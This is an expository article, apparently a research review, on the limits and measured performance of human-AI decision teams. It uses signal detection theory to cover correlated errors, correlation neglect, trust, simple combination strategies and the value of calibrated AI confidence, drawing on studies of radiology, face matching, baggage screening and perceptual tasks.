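At a correlation of 0.3, the ceiling has already lost more than half of the person's contribution. At 0.75, the person adds nothing to the AI, despite having a respectable d′ of 1.5. This happens whenever ρ equals the weaker party's d′ divided by the stronger one's. (Above that point the ceiling rises again, but only because the ideal team would count the person's evidence negatively, as a clue to errors that both parties share. People are unlikely to use evidence this way.)

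Most of the loss in d′ comes from the overlap itself. When the correlation is 0.3, ignoring it lowers d′ by less than a further 0.01. Ignoring it matters more at high correlations, and above about 0.59 it makes this team worse than the AI alone.

A researcher who assumes independence can therefore mistake a good team for a poor one. The 12 radiologists in the reader study described earlier had a d′ of 2.13 alone and 2.48 with AI. If the AI was as good as they were and shared all its evidence, the highest d′ they could reach together would be 3.01 if its evidence was independent of theirs, but 2.46 if the correlation was 0.5. Depending on the correlation, the radiologists may have used all of the AI's information or failed to use much of it.

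### How far people and AI systems err together

Recent measurements suggest that human and AI errors are substantially correlated. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models 3,957 items that resemble the work of overseeing an AI, such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans. Three people rated each item, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini. A person therefore adds more to one of these models than the other model does.

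These figures describe whether answers were right or wrong, and the underlying evidence is more strongly correlated. If the evidence is normally distributed, an error correlation of 0.41 at the accuracies in this study corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. The correlation for a single rater is probably somewhat lower, because a vote among three removes some of the errors that only one person makes.

Shi and colleagues use a different measure of the potential benefit of combining human and AI answers. The human answers were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet's 65.3%. An "oracle" that picked the right answer whenever either party had it would score 78.0%, but no real team has such an oracle, because it would need to know the right answer already. By the formula above, two parties with these accuracies and a ρ of 0.6 would score about 66% if they combined their evidence optimally, and only 69% even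 if their evidence were fully independent.

This may be why the automatic methods that Shi and colleagues tested for choosing between the human's and the model's answer gained so little. Across 260 configurations, even the policies that did best on the test items averaged 0.3 percentage points below the more accurate of the human and the model alone. The conversion is rough, because the items came from very different tasks and were not all yes-or-no questions. A method that took into account which party was better at which task could beat the 66%.

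When people saw a model's suggestions, their errors overlapped more with the model's. With one form of help, people were right in 20.6% of the cases Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7%. Even the ideal user described earlier would show such a drop, so researchers should estimate ρ from answers people give without seeing the advice.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also found a positive correlation between people's errors and language models' errors in predicting events and the results of social science experiments. Prompting the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

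### Counting the same evidence twice

When two sources overlap, a person who treats them as independent counts the shared information twice, an error known as correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit of AI advice as the value of what the AI adds to the person's own information, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. Someone who combines evidence ideally is never worse off for receiving more of it. With correlation neglect, the penalty can exceed the added value, in which case informative advice makes decisions worse.

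In November 2026 the same group published a version that translates directly into d′. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) represents evidence as small independent cues, some of which the person and the AI share. If each cue has a d′ of 0.5, a person with 9 cues has a d′ of 1.5 and an AI with 16 has a d′ of 2.0, because squared d′ values add. If they share no cues, the team has 25 and its maximum d′ is 2.5.

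The model's overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. It is related to the correlation by

ρ = λ × d′A / d′H

If the person and the AI share 4 cues, λ is 4/16, or 0.25, and ρ is 0.33. If all 9 of the person's cues are among the AI's 16, ρ is 0.75. The person added nothing at that correlation because the AI already had all of their evidence.

The formula for the ceiling assumes that each party reports only a single total, so the shared cues can't be identified. With 4 shared cues, the formula gives a d′ of 2.19, but the team's 21 different cues are enough for 2.29. A person who sees the AI's individual reasons could recognise the duplicates and discard them, and so do better than the best possible weighting of the two totals.

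Two further quantities describe the person's behaviour. Awareness runs from 0, for someone who treats the two sources as independent, to 1, for someone who allows fully for the overlap. Trust is a multiplier on the AI's evidence, with 1 meaning that the person applies no discount. For someone with no awareness,

combined evidence = person's log likelihood ratio + trust × AI's log likelihood ratio

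Suppose the person with 9 cues gets advice from a weak AI with only 4, all of which the person already has. Ideally, they would ignore it. If they don't know that the evidence overlaps and trust the AI fully, they count 4 cues twice and the other 5 once, and their d′ falls from 1.50 to 1.42. If they still don't know about the overlap but trust the AI only half as much, their d′ falls to 1.47, because distrust partly makes up for the double-counting.

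The person alone, the team or the AI alone may be the most accurate, depending on the AI's d′ and the overlap. The next table converts Kong and colleagues' formulas to d′ for a person with a d′ of 1.5 who is unaware of the overlap. The team is the most accurate when the AI's d′ falls between the two limits.

| Overlap λ | Trust | Person alone is best if the AI's d′ is below | AI alone is best if its d′ is above |
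|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | never | 2.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | never | 2.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | never | 1.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | never | 1.78 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.34 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.54 |

The range of AI strength in which the team does best narrows as the person and the AI share more cues. Trust raises both limits of this range, because a trusting person is hurt more by a weak, redundant AI but gains more from a strong one. The best level of trust therefore depends on the AI. If the person trusts the AI fully, its advice can make their decisions worse only when the AI shares more than half of its cues with them.

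With full awareness and full trust, the ideal team is always at least as accurate as either member, so neither of the outer regions exists. Kong and colleagues conclude that if a real team does worse than one of its members, the cause must be how the person combines the evidence.

For a person without awareness, any overlap also means that a sufficiently good AI will be more accurate alone than with the person. If an AI improves by drawing more cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected λ stays constant. But a constant share of a growing number of cues covers more of what the person knows, so the person has less to add and still double-counts the shared cues. An AI that improved by finding cues people lack would reduce λ and delay the point at which it does better alone.

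### The ChatBench estimates

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered a question alone, rated their confidence, consulted either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Both AI models date from 2024, so their accuracy is out of date, but the results are still evidence about people. The analysis used 2,199 pairs of answers in which the AI recommended a definite option.

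Accuracy rose from 61.2% before the advice to 82.4% after it. The ceilings in the table are approximate because calculating them meant treating the questions as yes-or-no decisions, using the workers' overall accuracy for both AI models, and assuming independent evidence.

| | AI alone | Team | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 80% |

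The teams with GPT-4o were significantly less accurate than GPT-4o alone, while the teams with Llama did not differ significantly from Llama alone. Kong and colleagues attribute nearly all of the difference in how much the two models helped people to how good the models were, since people treated both in much the same way. These workers also had little to contribute. On their own they had a d′ of about 0.6, against 2.4 for GPT-4o, so even perfect combination would have improved on GPT-4o by less than one percentage point. Newer models answer such questions more accurately, so people with this level of skill have even less to add.

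The estimated overlap, λ, was small, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to 0.04 in physics and almost 0 in moral reasoning. When the AI is much better than the person, their evidence can be far from independent even if λ is small. With the d′ values above, λ values of 0.07 and 0.13 correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. The data show that people had some awareness, but not how much.

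The estimate for trust was 0.285, meaning that people gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. This probably exaggerates their distrust. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence on a question by how often the AI got that question right in up to 50 attempts. The workers saw only one answer, so they could not know whether the AI would have been right 49 times out of 50 or only 30. Even workers who trusted the AI appropriately on average would have responded too weakly to differences in its accuracy between questions.

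The same problem affects the estimated benefit of better trust. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settled each disagreement using the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. Some of this gain comes from information about the AI that workers never received. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest that people could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not. The workers may thus have used individual cues that the confidence and accuracy measures leave out.

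### Whether the ceiling is a fair standard

To reach the ceiling exactly, a person must know their own d′, the AI's d′ and the correlation between the two sources of evidence. Few people know any of these. In *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* (2002), Sorkin reports that the expertise, bias and correlation of different sources affected how much weight team members gave them, but not always in the best way.

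Getting close to the ceiling takes much less knowledge than reaching it, at least when the evidence is independent. One simple rule is to rely entirely on the better party if its d′ is more than 2.4 times the other's, and otherwise to weight both equally. This rule always achieves at least 92% of the ceiling, so the difficulty of finding exact weights cannot explain a much larger shortfall. The AI can also help by reporting a well-calibrated probability, because the log odds of that probability already give the AI's evidence the right weight.

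People have a better reason for falling short of the best joint performance when they don't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder asked when such a person can be certain of benefiting from the AI. If the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the person only needs to know that the AI's advice has at least some minimum relationship with the truth, because they can then safely give it a small positive weight. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI must also exceed a standard that rises with the correlation and with the person's accuracy.

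Their proof concerns numerical predictions, but the same reasoning works for d′. A small positive weight on the AI's evidence raises team discrimination only if d′A is greater than ρ × d′H. For a person with a d′ of 1.5, the AI's d′ must exceed 0.45 if the correlation is 0.3, and 0.90 if it is 0.6. Someone who gives an untested AI little weight may therefore be acting sensibly, even if the AI later turns out to be good and the team's results look like disuse.

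The ceiling can also be too low. It assumes that each party's d′ is the same in every case, but a radiologist may be better at one kind of tumour and an AI at another. Suppose that the person has a d′ of 2.5 and the AI 0.5 in half of the cases, that these values are reversed in the other half, and that their evidence is independent within each half. Each party then has an overall d′ of about 1.33, which gives a ceiling of 1.88. This pattern also produces a slightly negative correlation, and allowing for it raises the ceiling to about 2.1. But if the team knows which kind of case it has, it can weight the evidence accordingly and reach 2.55. Calculating a separate ceiling for each recognisable kind of case avoids this error.

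Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make no assumptions about distributions and consider only which answers are right. A team beats the AI if its final decisions correct more errors in the AI's answers than they introduce, and it beats the person if the same is true of the person's initial judgments. This test doesn't require d′ and works for any correlation, but it shows only whether a team did better than both members, not how much better it could have done.

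Campagner and colleagues use independence as a baseline in part of their theory, which they describe as an idealised setting where neither party sees the other's answer. Keeping the answers separate does not guarantee independence, however, because a blurred image can mislead both parties. In seven clinical case studies, they found that a large advantage for the AI could stop a team from beating it, because people corrected fewer of its errors. The ceiling could partly explain this even if people do not become passive. When the AI is much better than the person and their evidence overlaps, even an ideal user would seldom have good reason to overrule it.

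## How people actually combine their judgment with an aid's

Researchers can learn how people use an aid by calculating how well several simple strategies would perform and checking which one real teams most resemble. They measure each person's d′ without the aid and combine it with the aid's d′ to predict the team's discrimination under each strategy. This method, called benchmarking, is more informative than comparing teams only with the ceiling, because a team that falls short of the ceiling may still beat the aid or may do worse than a person who simply copies it.

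### Four simple strategies

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with that of seven strategies. Three are optimal combination, equal weighting and the contingent criterion model with ideal shifts. The other four are simpler and combine only yes-or-no answers.

A person who defers to the better party ignores a worse aid and copies a better one:

team d′ = the larger of the person's d′ and the aid's d′

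Under Pollack and Madans's rule of answering yes whenever either party does, the team misses a signal only when both parties miss it:

team hit rate = 1 − (1 − person's hit rate) × (1 − aid's hit rate)

A person can also settle each disagreement by a coin flip. Since the coin makes no difference when the two agree, this amounts to following the aid on half of all cases:

team hit rate = ½ × (person's hit rate + aid's hit rate)

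Finally, a person can follow the aid as often as it is reliable. If r is the aid's reliability,

team hit rate = r × aid's hit rate + (1 − r) × person's hit rate

Replacing the hit rates in these formulas with false alarm rates gives the team's false alarm rate. Psychologists call the last strategy probability matching. People often do something similar when they guess which of two outcomes will come next. If one outcome occurs 70% of the time, they tend to guess it on about 70% of trials, which makes them right about 58% of the time. They would be right 70% of the time if they guessed it on every trial.

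Coin flipping and probability matching are both forms of blind following. A blind follower's accuracy always lies between the person's unaided accuracy and the aid's, so it cannot exceed the better of the two. It also does not depend on whether the person and the aid err on the same cases, so overlapping evidence cannot explain why a team does worse than the aid alone.

### Blue and orange dots

Bartlett and McCarley's three dot experiments had 40, 37 and 36 participants from Flinders University in Australia. They imagined they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral into blue and orange strains. The dominant colour made up only 52% of each image on average. After practice, each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, in either order. The aid had a d′ of 3.0 and a neutral criterion, so it was right 93% of the time, and the participants knew this figure. Its verdict appeared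 for one second before the image. After every answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

The first and third experiments displayed both the aid's verdict and the strength of its evidence, while the second displayed only the verdict. The third also added a running score, with five points gained for each correct answer and five lost for each error.

The aid raised d′ by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments. The table compares the final results with the seven strategies. The second column is calculated for a person with a d′ of 2.2, roughly the participants' average without the aid. The other columns show how far each strategy's prediction exceeded the team discrimination participants reached.

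| Strategy | Predicted team d′ | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal combination | 3.72 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Equal weighting | 3.68 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Ideal criterion shifts | 3.37 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Yes if either says yes | 3.23 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Defer to the better party | 3.00 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
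| Probability matching | 2.93 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | 2.55 | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.27 |

Participants reached a team d′ of about 2.7. Their accuracy rose from about 84% alone to 90% with the aid, but they would have been right 93% of the time if they had copied the aid's answers. In the second experiment, the aid gave only a verdict, so the fair comparison is with someone who shifts their criterion ideally in response to each verdict. Participants' team d′ fell 0.65 short of that standard.

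None of the seven strategies describes how these participants made their decisions. Probability matching came closest to the observed d′ but missed the criteria badly. The coin flip missed the criteria by only about 0.2 in each direction but underestimated d′. The remaining strategies did worse on one measure or both. For instance, a person who says yes whenever either party does would never overrule a yes from the aid, and these participants often did.

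### Bags and faces

Judging dots is an unusual task, so researchers repeated the comparison with more realistic ones. *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* had people search simulated baggage images with an aid that was also right 93% of the time. Its three experiments varied when the advice appeared, how certain people could be about what the target was, and how common targets were. In all three, performance was similar and came closest to the coin flip, so people used the aid less efficiently than in the dot experiments.

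The face-matching evidence comes from Carragher and Hancock's (2022) *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Online participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, first alone for 84 pairs and then with a simulated recognition system for another 84. The system erred on pairs that were relatively difficult for a real algorithm, except in the last experiment, where Carragher and Hancock chose pairs that were either very easy or very hard for people.

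Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed these data in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* and found that the teams came closest to the least efficient strategies. To show how close, the last column of the table applies the coin-flip formula to the published averages, assuming neutral criteria.

| Simulated system | Person alone | System alone | Team | Coin flip |
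|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 97.6% of pairs | 1.67 | 3.96 | 2.34 | 2.42 |
| Right on 97.6%, with a similarity score | 1.63 | 3.96 | 2.52 | 2.39 |
| Right on 92.9% | 1.70 | 2.93 | 2.28 | 2.21 |
| Right on 92.9%, accuracy not stated | 1.55 | 2.93 | 2.08 | 2.11 |
| Right on 90.5%, errors on easy pairs | 1.58 | 2.62 | 2.27 | 2.03 |
| Right on 90.5%, errors on hard pairs | 1.67 | 2.62 | 2.13 | 2.09 |

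The coin-flip model predicts most of these results to within about 0.1. Probability matching would have produced a d′ of 3.8 with the most accurate system, far higher than participants achieved.

Recent experiments with a real AI also found that human–AI teams did worse than they could have. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used predictions from Facenet, a 2015 face-recognition model that was right on 92.9% of the face pairs used. In three experiments, people generally did better with the model's advice, but on average the teams did not beat the model alone.

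Some people beat the aid, but this is weak evidence that they had a better strategy. In another face-matching study, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), a few of the 160 participants got every pair right with help from a system that was right 95% of the time. Each person judged only 40 pairs with the system's help, and the average accuracy was 91%. If everyone's true accuracy had been 91%, about four participants would still have scored perfectly by chance.

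Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers could use probability matching to predict roughly how well people will do with a new aid. The results for bags and faces make it safer to treat this prediction as the upper end of a range, with the coin flip as the lower end. For a person with a d′ of 1.5 and an aid with a d′ of 2.0, the range is 1.74 to 1.91. This pair would therefore probably do worse than the aid alone, although ideal criterion shifts would give 2.27.

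### A stronger aid and a weaker one

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, compared an aid that was better than its users with one that was worse. Eighty students in Tel Aviv inspected products, half of them faulty, by judging the lengths of bars on a screen. Working alone, the students had an average d′ of 1.79. They then made 200 decisions with an aid that was right either 90% of the time (a d′ of 2.6) or 70% of the time (1.05). Everyone received feedback during training, but only half kept receiving it after each decision in the main experiment.

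With the stronger aid, team d′ was 2.48 with feedback and 2.00 without it. Without feedback, the team's d′ was not significantly higher than that of students working alone. With the weaker aid, team d′ was about 1.6 in both groups, significantly lower than without any aid. Feedback helped only the users of the stronger aid, and even with feedback they did slightly worse than the aid alone.

Under the contingent criterion model, students using the weaker aid would have raised their team discrimination to 1.98 if they had shifted their criterion by 0.47 in each direction. This contradicts Wiczorek and Meyer's argument that they should have ignored the aid because it could not improve their discrimination. The students' average shifts were close to 0.47, at about 0.55 with feedback and 0.35 without, so their performance should have improved, but it got worse.

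Blind following could explain this, because it also makes the criterion appear to shift but brings less benefit from the aid than a real shift would. The next table uses
each group's average shift to show what team discrimination would be if people only shifted their criterion, or if they only followed the aid blindly on a fixed share of cases.

| | Average shift | Criterion shifts only | Blind following only | Observed team d′ |
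|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot experiments | 0.64 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Stronger aid, feedback | 1.15 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Stronger aid, no feedback | 0.70 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Weaker aid, feedback | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Weaker aid, no feedback | 0.35 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Every observed value is closer to what blind following predicts than to what criterion shifts predict. These calculations use group averages, which can hide differences between people. If some people shifted too little and others too far, the average shift could look right while most people did worse than the model predicts. But such differences cannot easily explain the results with the weaker aid, where anyone whose shift was between zero and twice the ideal size would have kept a d′ of at least 1.79. Tiredness might explain part of the loss, since the students always used the aid last, after 200 other trials.

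### Shifting on some cases and following on others

The mixture model that Tikhomirov and colleagues favoured assumes that on each trial people choose at random between shifting their criterion and deferring to the aid. In two experiments, it fitted the data better than models with only one of these strategies.

The mixture can also explain the results of the dot experiments, where the observed d′ lies between the values for the two pure strategies. Bartlett and McCarley compared only the pure strategies and did not fit a mixture.

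It is less likely that people choose at random when to follow the aid. In Carragher and Hancock's last experiment, one system erred on pairs that people alone got right about 96% of the time, and the other erred on pairs that they got right about 45% of the time. If people had blindly followed the system on a random half of all pairs, wrong advice would have lowered accuracy by about 48 percentage points on the easy pairs and 22 on the hard ones. In fact, accuracy fell more on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, so people must have relied on the system more when they were unsure of their own answer, as the contingent criterion model predicts.

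The coin-flip model can therefore predict how well a face-matching team performs even if the person on the team doesn't decide that way. Deferring to the system mainly in difficult cases should work better than a coin flip, but in most of these experiments the system tended to make errors on pairs that people also found difficult, which would have reduced the benefit.

### Pairs of people

McCarley reported in a 2020 talk, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, that people working with an aid with a d′ of 3 were substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. Under equal weighting, which matched the results of Bahrami and colleagues' human pairs, two people with d′ values of 2.2 and 3.0 would reach 3.68 together, but participants in the dot experiments reached about 2.7 with an aid whose d′ was 3.0.

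Wiczorek and Meyer liken their results to those of Bahrami and colleagues' unequal pairs, but unequal ability does not explain them. Equal weighting makes a pair worse than its better member only when the weaker member's d′ is below 41% of the better one's, and in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment it was always at least 58%. Two people with the same abilities as a student and the stronger aid should have reached a d′ of about 3.1 together, and two with the same abilities as a student and the weaker aid about 2.0. The students did much worse than this with either aid.

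The comparison does not show that people use advice badly because it comes from a machine. Members of the human pairs could learn how sure the other was through discussion, which is not possible with an aid that gives the answer "orange" before the image appears. To separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the procedure, experiments would need to present the same advice in the same way and vary only whether people believe it comes from a person or a machine.

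### Why people overrule a better aid

People can do as well as a strong aid without understanding signal detection theory if they copy its answers, which takes no calculation and less effort than judging the case themselves. The difficulty of combining evidence may explain why people fall short of the best performance possible from combining their judgment with the aid's, but not why they do worse than the aid alone.

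One common explanation is that people rely on an aid when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and on their own judgment otherwise. Wiczorek and Meyer found only partial support for this. Students who trusted their aid more after training later achieved higher team discrimination, with a correlation of 0.32. Their confidence in their own decisions did not predict how they used the aid. Students trusted the weaker aid less than themselves but still used it.

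The students' average confidence in themselves was 3.48 on a five-point scale, and their average trust in the stronger aid was 3.35. Wiczorek and Meyer take this as a sign that the students were poorly calibrated, because the aid was clearly better. But the two ratings are not strictly comparable, because someone can be fairly confident in their own decisions and trust a machine fairly well without believing that both are equally accurate.

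Carragher and colleagues found more support for the explanation. They subtracted people's confidence in their own face matching from their trust in the system, and this difference correlated at 0.32 with how much of the possible improvement people achieved. Self-confidence alone correlated at only −0.17. Wiczorek and Meyer's sample of 80 was too small to detect such a weak relationship reliably, so the two studies may not disagree.

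Overconfidence is an unlikely cause in the study by Carragher and colleagues. After working alone, participants estimated that they had been right on 64% of pairs, when they had been right on 82%. They estimated the system's accuracy at 88%, although they had been told it was 95%. They therefore believed the system was much more accurate than they were. When asked how accurate they would be with its help, they predicted 81.5% on average. Only 12 of the 160 participants expected to beat the system's stated accuracy, and 127 expected to do worse.

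These predictions suggest that many people never intended to copy the system. Someone who expects to be right 64% of the time alone, and expects the system to be right 88% of the time, would predict 81.5% accuracy if they planned to follow it blindly on 73% of pairs. The actual results correspond to following it on 71%. People may not reason this way, but the two figures are close.

Wiczorek and Meyer propose that people overrule a strong aid because they want to contribute. If the task is theirs and the aid is only there to help, always copying it may feel like failing to do the job. People who see the aid as a partner may also accept some advice from a weak one, because ignoring a partner completely seems wrong. Wiczorek and Meyer cite a study of advice between people in which experts accepted about 20% of the advice from novices, and even novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice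 they received. Their explanation fits both the disuse of the stronger aid and the poor use of the weaker one, but they proposed it after seeing their results and did not test it.

The instructions may have encouraged people to contribute their own judgment. Bartlett and McCarley told participants that they were free to disagree with the aid and should "use your own best judgement". Carragher and Hancock told participants to correct the system when they thought it was wrong. Participants could reasonably have concluded that the researchers did not want them to copy every answer. If so, some of the disuse reflects how people understood the task, and an employer who gives similar instructions should expect similar behaviour.

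Low stakes are a less convincing explanation. Carragher and Hancock paid participants £2.50 for a session of about 18 minutes and acknowledge that they may have taken the task less seriously than professionals would. But participants who wanted to save effort could have copied the system's answers and scored higher. Carelessness could explain these results only if participants made hasty judgments of their own instead.

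*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared certified airport screeners with novices. A diagnostic aid significantly improved the novices' detection but not the screeners'. The difference between the two groups' gains was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and the screeners had less to gain because they were already much better at the task. Still, the result gives no sign that professionals use an aid better than volunteers do.

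### What feedback, points and information changed

Of the changes these researchers tried, feedback after every decision made the clearest difference. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, it raised team discrimination with the stronger aid by 0.48. In their abstract, they attribute part of this gain to greater trust, but the ratings do not support that, since trust in the stronger aid was 3.4 with feedback and 3.3 without. Feedback also did not make people less confident. It may have worked more directly, by showing people how often they were wrong when they overruled the aid.

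Feedback might also explain why people's performance resembles different strategies in different tasks. Participants in the dot experiments received feedback after every answer and came closest to probability matching, while Carragher and Hancock's participants received none and came closest to the coin flip. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, probability matching predicts a d′ of 2.47 with the stronger aid, almost exactly the result with feedback. The coin flip predicts 2.14, closer to the result without it. The tasks differ in many other ways, so only an experiment that varies feedback within each task could confirm this explanation. Feedback is hard to provide in many jobs. Baggage screeners, for example, don't immediately learn whether a bag they passed was safe.

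Awarding points had little effect in the dot experiments. The gain from the aid was 0.10 larger with points than in the otherwise identical first experiment, but the plausible range was −0.27 to 0.47. The incentive was weak, because copying the aid over 100 aided trials would have earned about 430 points, compared with 400 for someone who was right 90% of the time. The experiment therefore does not show whether larger rewards would increase the gain.

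Telling people how accurate the aid is did not reliably help either. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, participants gained about as much from the system that was right on 92.9% of pairs whether or not they knew its accuracy. Kokje and colleagues described the same AI as 95% accurate, described it as 70% accurate, or gave no figure, and people improved most when given no figure.

Seeing examples of the system's decisions may help more. Before the aided part of their study, Carragher and colleagues showed participants two correct decisions by the system and one error. These participants then closed 71% of the gap between their own accuracy and the system's. In Carragher and Hancock's earlier experiments, which had no such examples, participants closed between 36% and 50% of the gap with the accurate systems. But the later study also used a different face test and recruited people in the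 United States instead of Britain, so the examples may not be the reason for the difference.

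## What the AI's confidence adds

A baggage detector that displays only "Danger" or "Safe" shows "Danger" whether the evidence of a threat is far above its cut-off or barely above it. A screener who could see the difference would know which alarms to overrule more readily. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, describes a graded aid as having several criteria on its evidence scale, so each message covers a narrower range of evidence.

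In the earlier example, the person has a d′ of 1.5, the aid has a d′ of 2.0, and half of all cases contain signals. A yes from this aid with no confidence rating is right 84% of the time. If the aid adds cut-offs one standard deviation above and below its first, a strong yes is right 96% of the time and a weak yes 72%. The table shows the best performance this pair could achieve with each kind of report. In the second row, the two cut-offs are 0.6 standard deviations from the midpoint.

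| What the aid displays | Best team d′ | Share of cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2.27 | 87.2% |
| Yes, uncertain or no | 2.39 | 88.4% |
| Strong or weak yes, weak or strong no | 2.43 | 88.8% |
| Exact strength of evidence | 2.50 | 89.4% |

One extra message provides roughly half of the possible gain, and even reporting the exact evidence adds only about two percentage points. Small experiments can miss a benefit of this size. Swanson's participants searched groups of irregular shapes for an abnormal "cell", with aids that all had a d′ of 2. The graded aids replaced weak advice with "uncertain", so their remaining advice was right 90% to 96% of the time, compared with 84% for the yes-or-no aid. Every aid improved detection, but the graded aids showed only a trend toward helping more.

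### Calibration and the order of confidence

An AI's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. An AI that is right in 70% of cases and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person decide which answers to overrule. Another AI might report 99% whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, but a person who noticed the pattern could catch every error.

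Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They measure it with an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation, as in the mammography studies, which compared signal cases with noise cases. Developers can often repair calibration by relabelling the confidence scale, but this leaves the AUC unchanged because it keeps the answers in the same order.

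Better calibration does not reliably improve decisions. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to do better when the AI's stated confidence was skewed away from its true accuracy. It also describes theoretical work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez on why ordinary calibration can fall short when the person has information the AI lacks. When the AI states 70% confidence, it might be right 70% of the time overall, but 90% of the time in cases that also look suspicious to the person and 50% in cases that do not. The two researchers propose calibrating the AI's confidence with the person's own confidence taken into account.

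### When a less accurate AI helps more

Li and Steyvers's model describes a person who answers a question, sees the AI's answer and confidence, and then chooses which answer to keep. The AI's confidence, expressed as log odds, follows one normal distribution when the AI is right and another, lower one when it is wrong. If m is the distance between their means in standard deviations, then

AUC = Φ(m / √2)

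The person should switch to the AI's answer when the AI's chance of being right, given its confidence, exceeds their own. Let h be the person's accuracy and a the AI's. The position of the switching point is

r = [ln(h / (1 − h)) − ln(a / (1 − a))] / m − m / 2

and the accuracy of the final answers is

h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + m)] + a × [1 − Φ(r)]

Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers whose confidence is too low for the person to switch, and Φ(r + m) is the corresponding share of its wrong answers. The first term therefore covers cases where people keep their own answer, and the second covers cases where they switch to a right answer from the AI.

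Suppose the person and the AI are each right 55% of the time and the AI's AUC is 0.99. Then m is 3.29 and r is −1.645. The person rejects 95% of the AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, and is right 77% of the time. With an AI that is right 66% of the time but has an AUC of 0.76, the person rejects 51% of its wrong answers and 17% of its right ones, and is right 71% of the time. The less accurate AI helps more because the person can better tell when to ignore it. This advantage disappears if the person is guessing, since a guesser should always follow the AI.

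Li and Steyvers tested these predictions with 110 people, who watched moving dots for three seconds and chose the most common of four colours. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. They learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials. The predictions in the table use the formula above and each group's accuracy before the advice.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | Predicted after advice | Observed after advice |
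|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 75% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The AI in the last row helped people significantly more than the AIs in the first three, despite being less accurate. People came close to the formula's predictions, although it assumes an ideal user who knows exactly what each confidence level means. The formula also assumes that the person is equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong, which is optimistic when the two tend to make the same errors. In a companion paper, *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers report that joint accuracy in image classification can improve when either the human's or the AI's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

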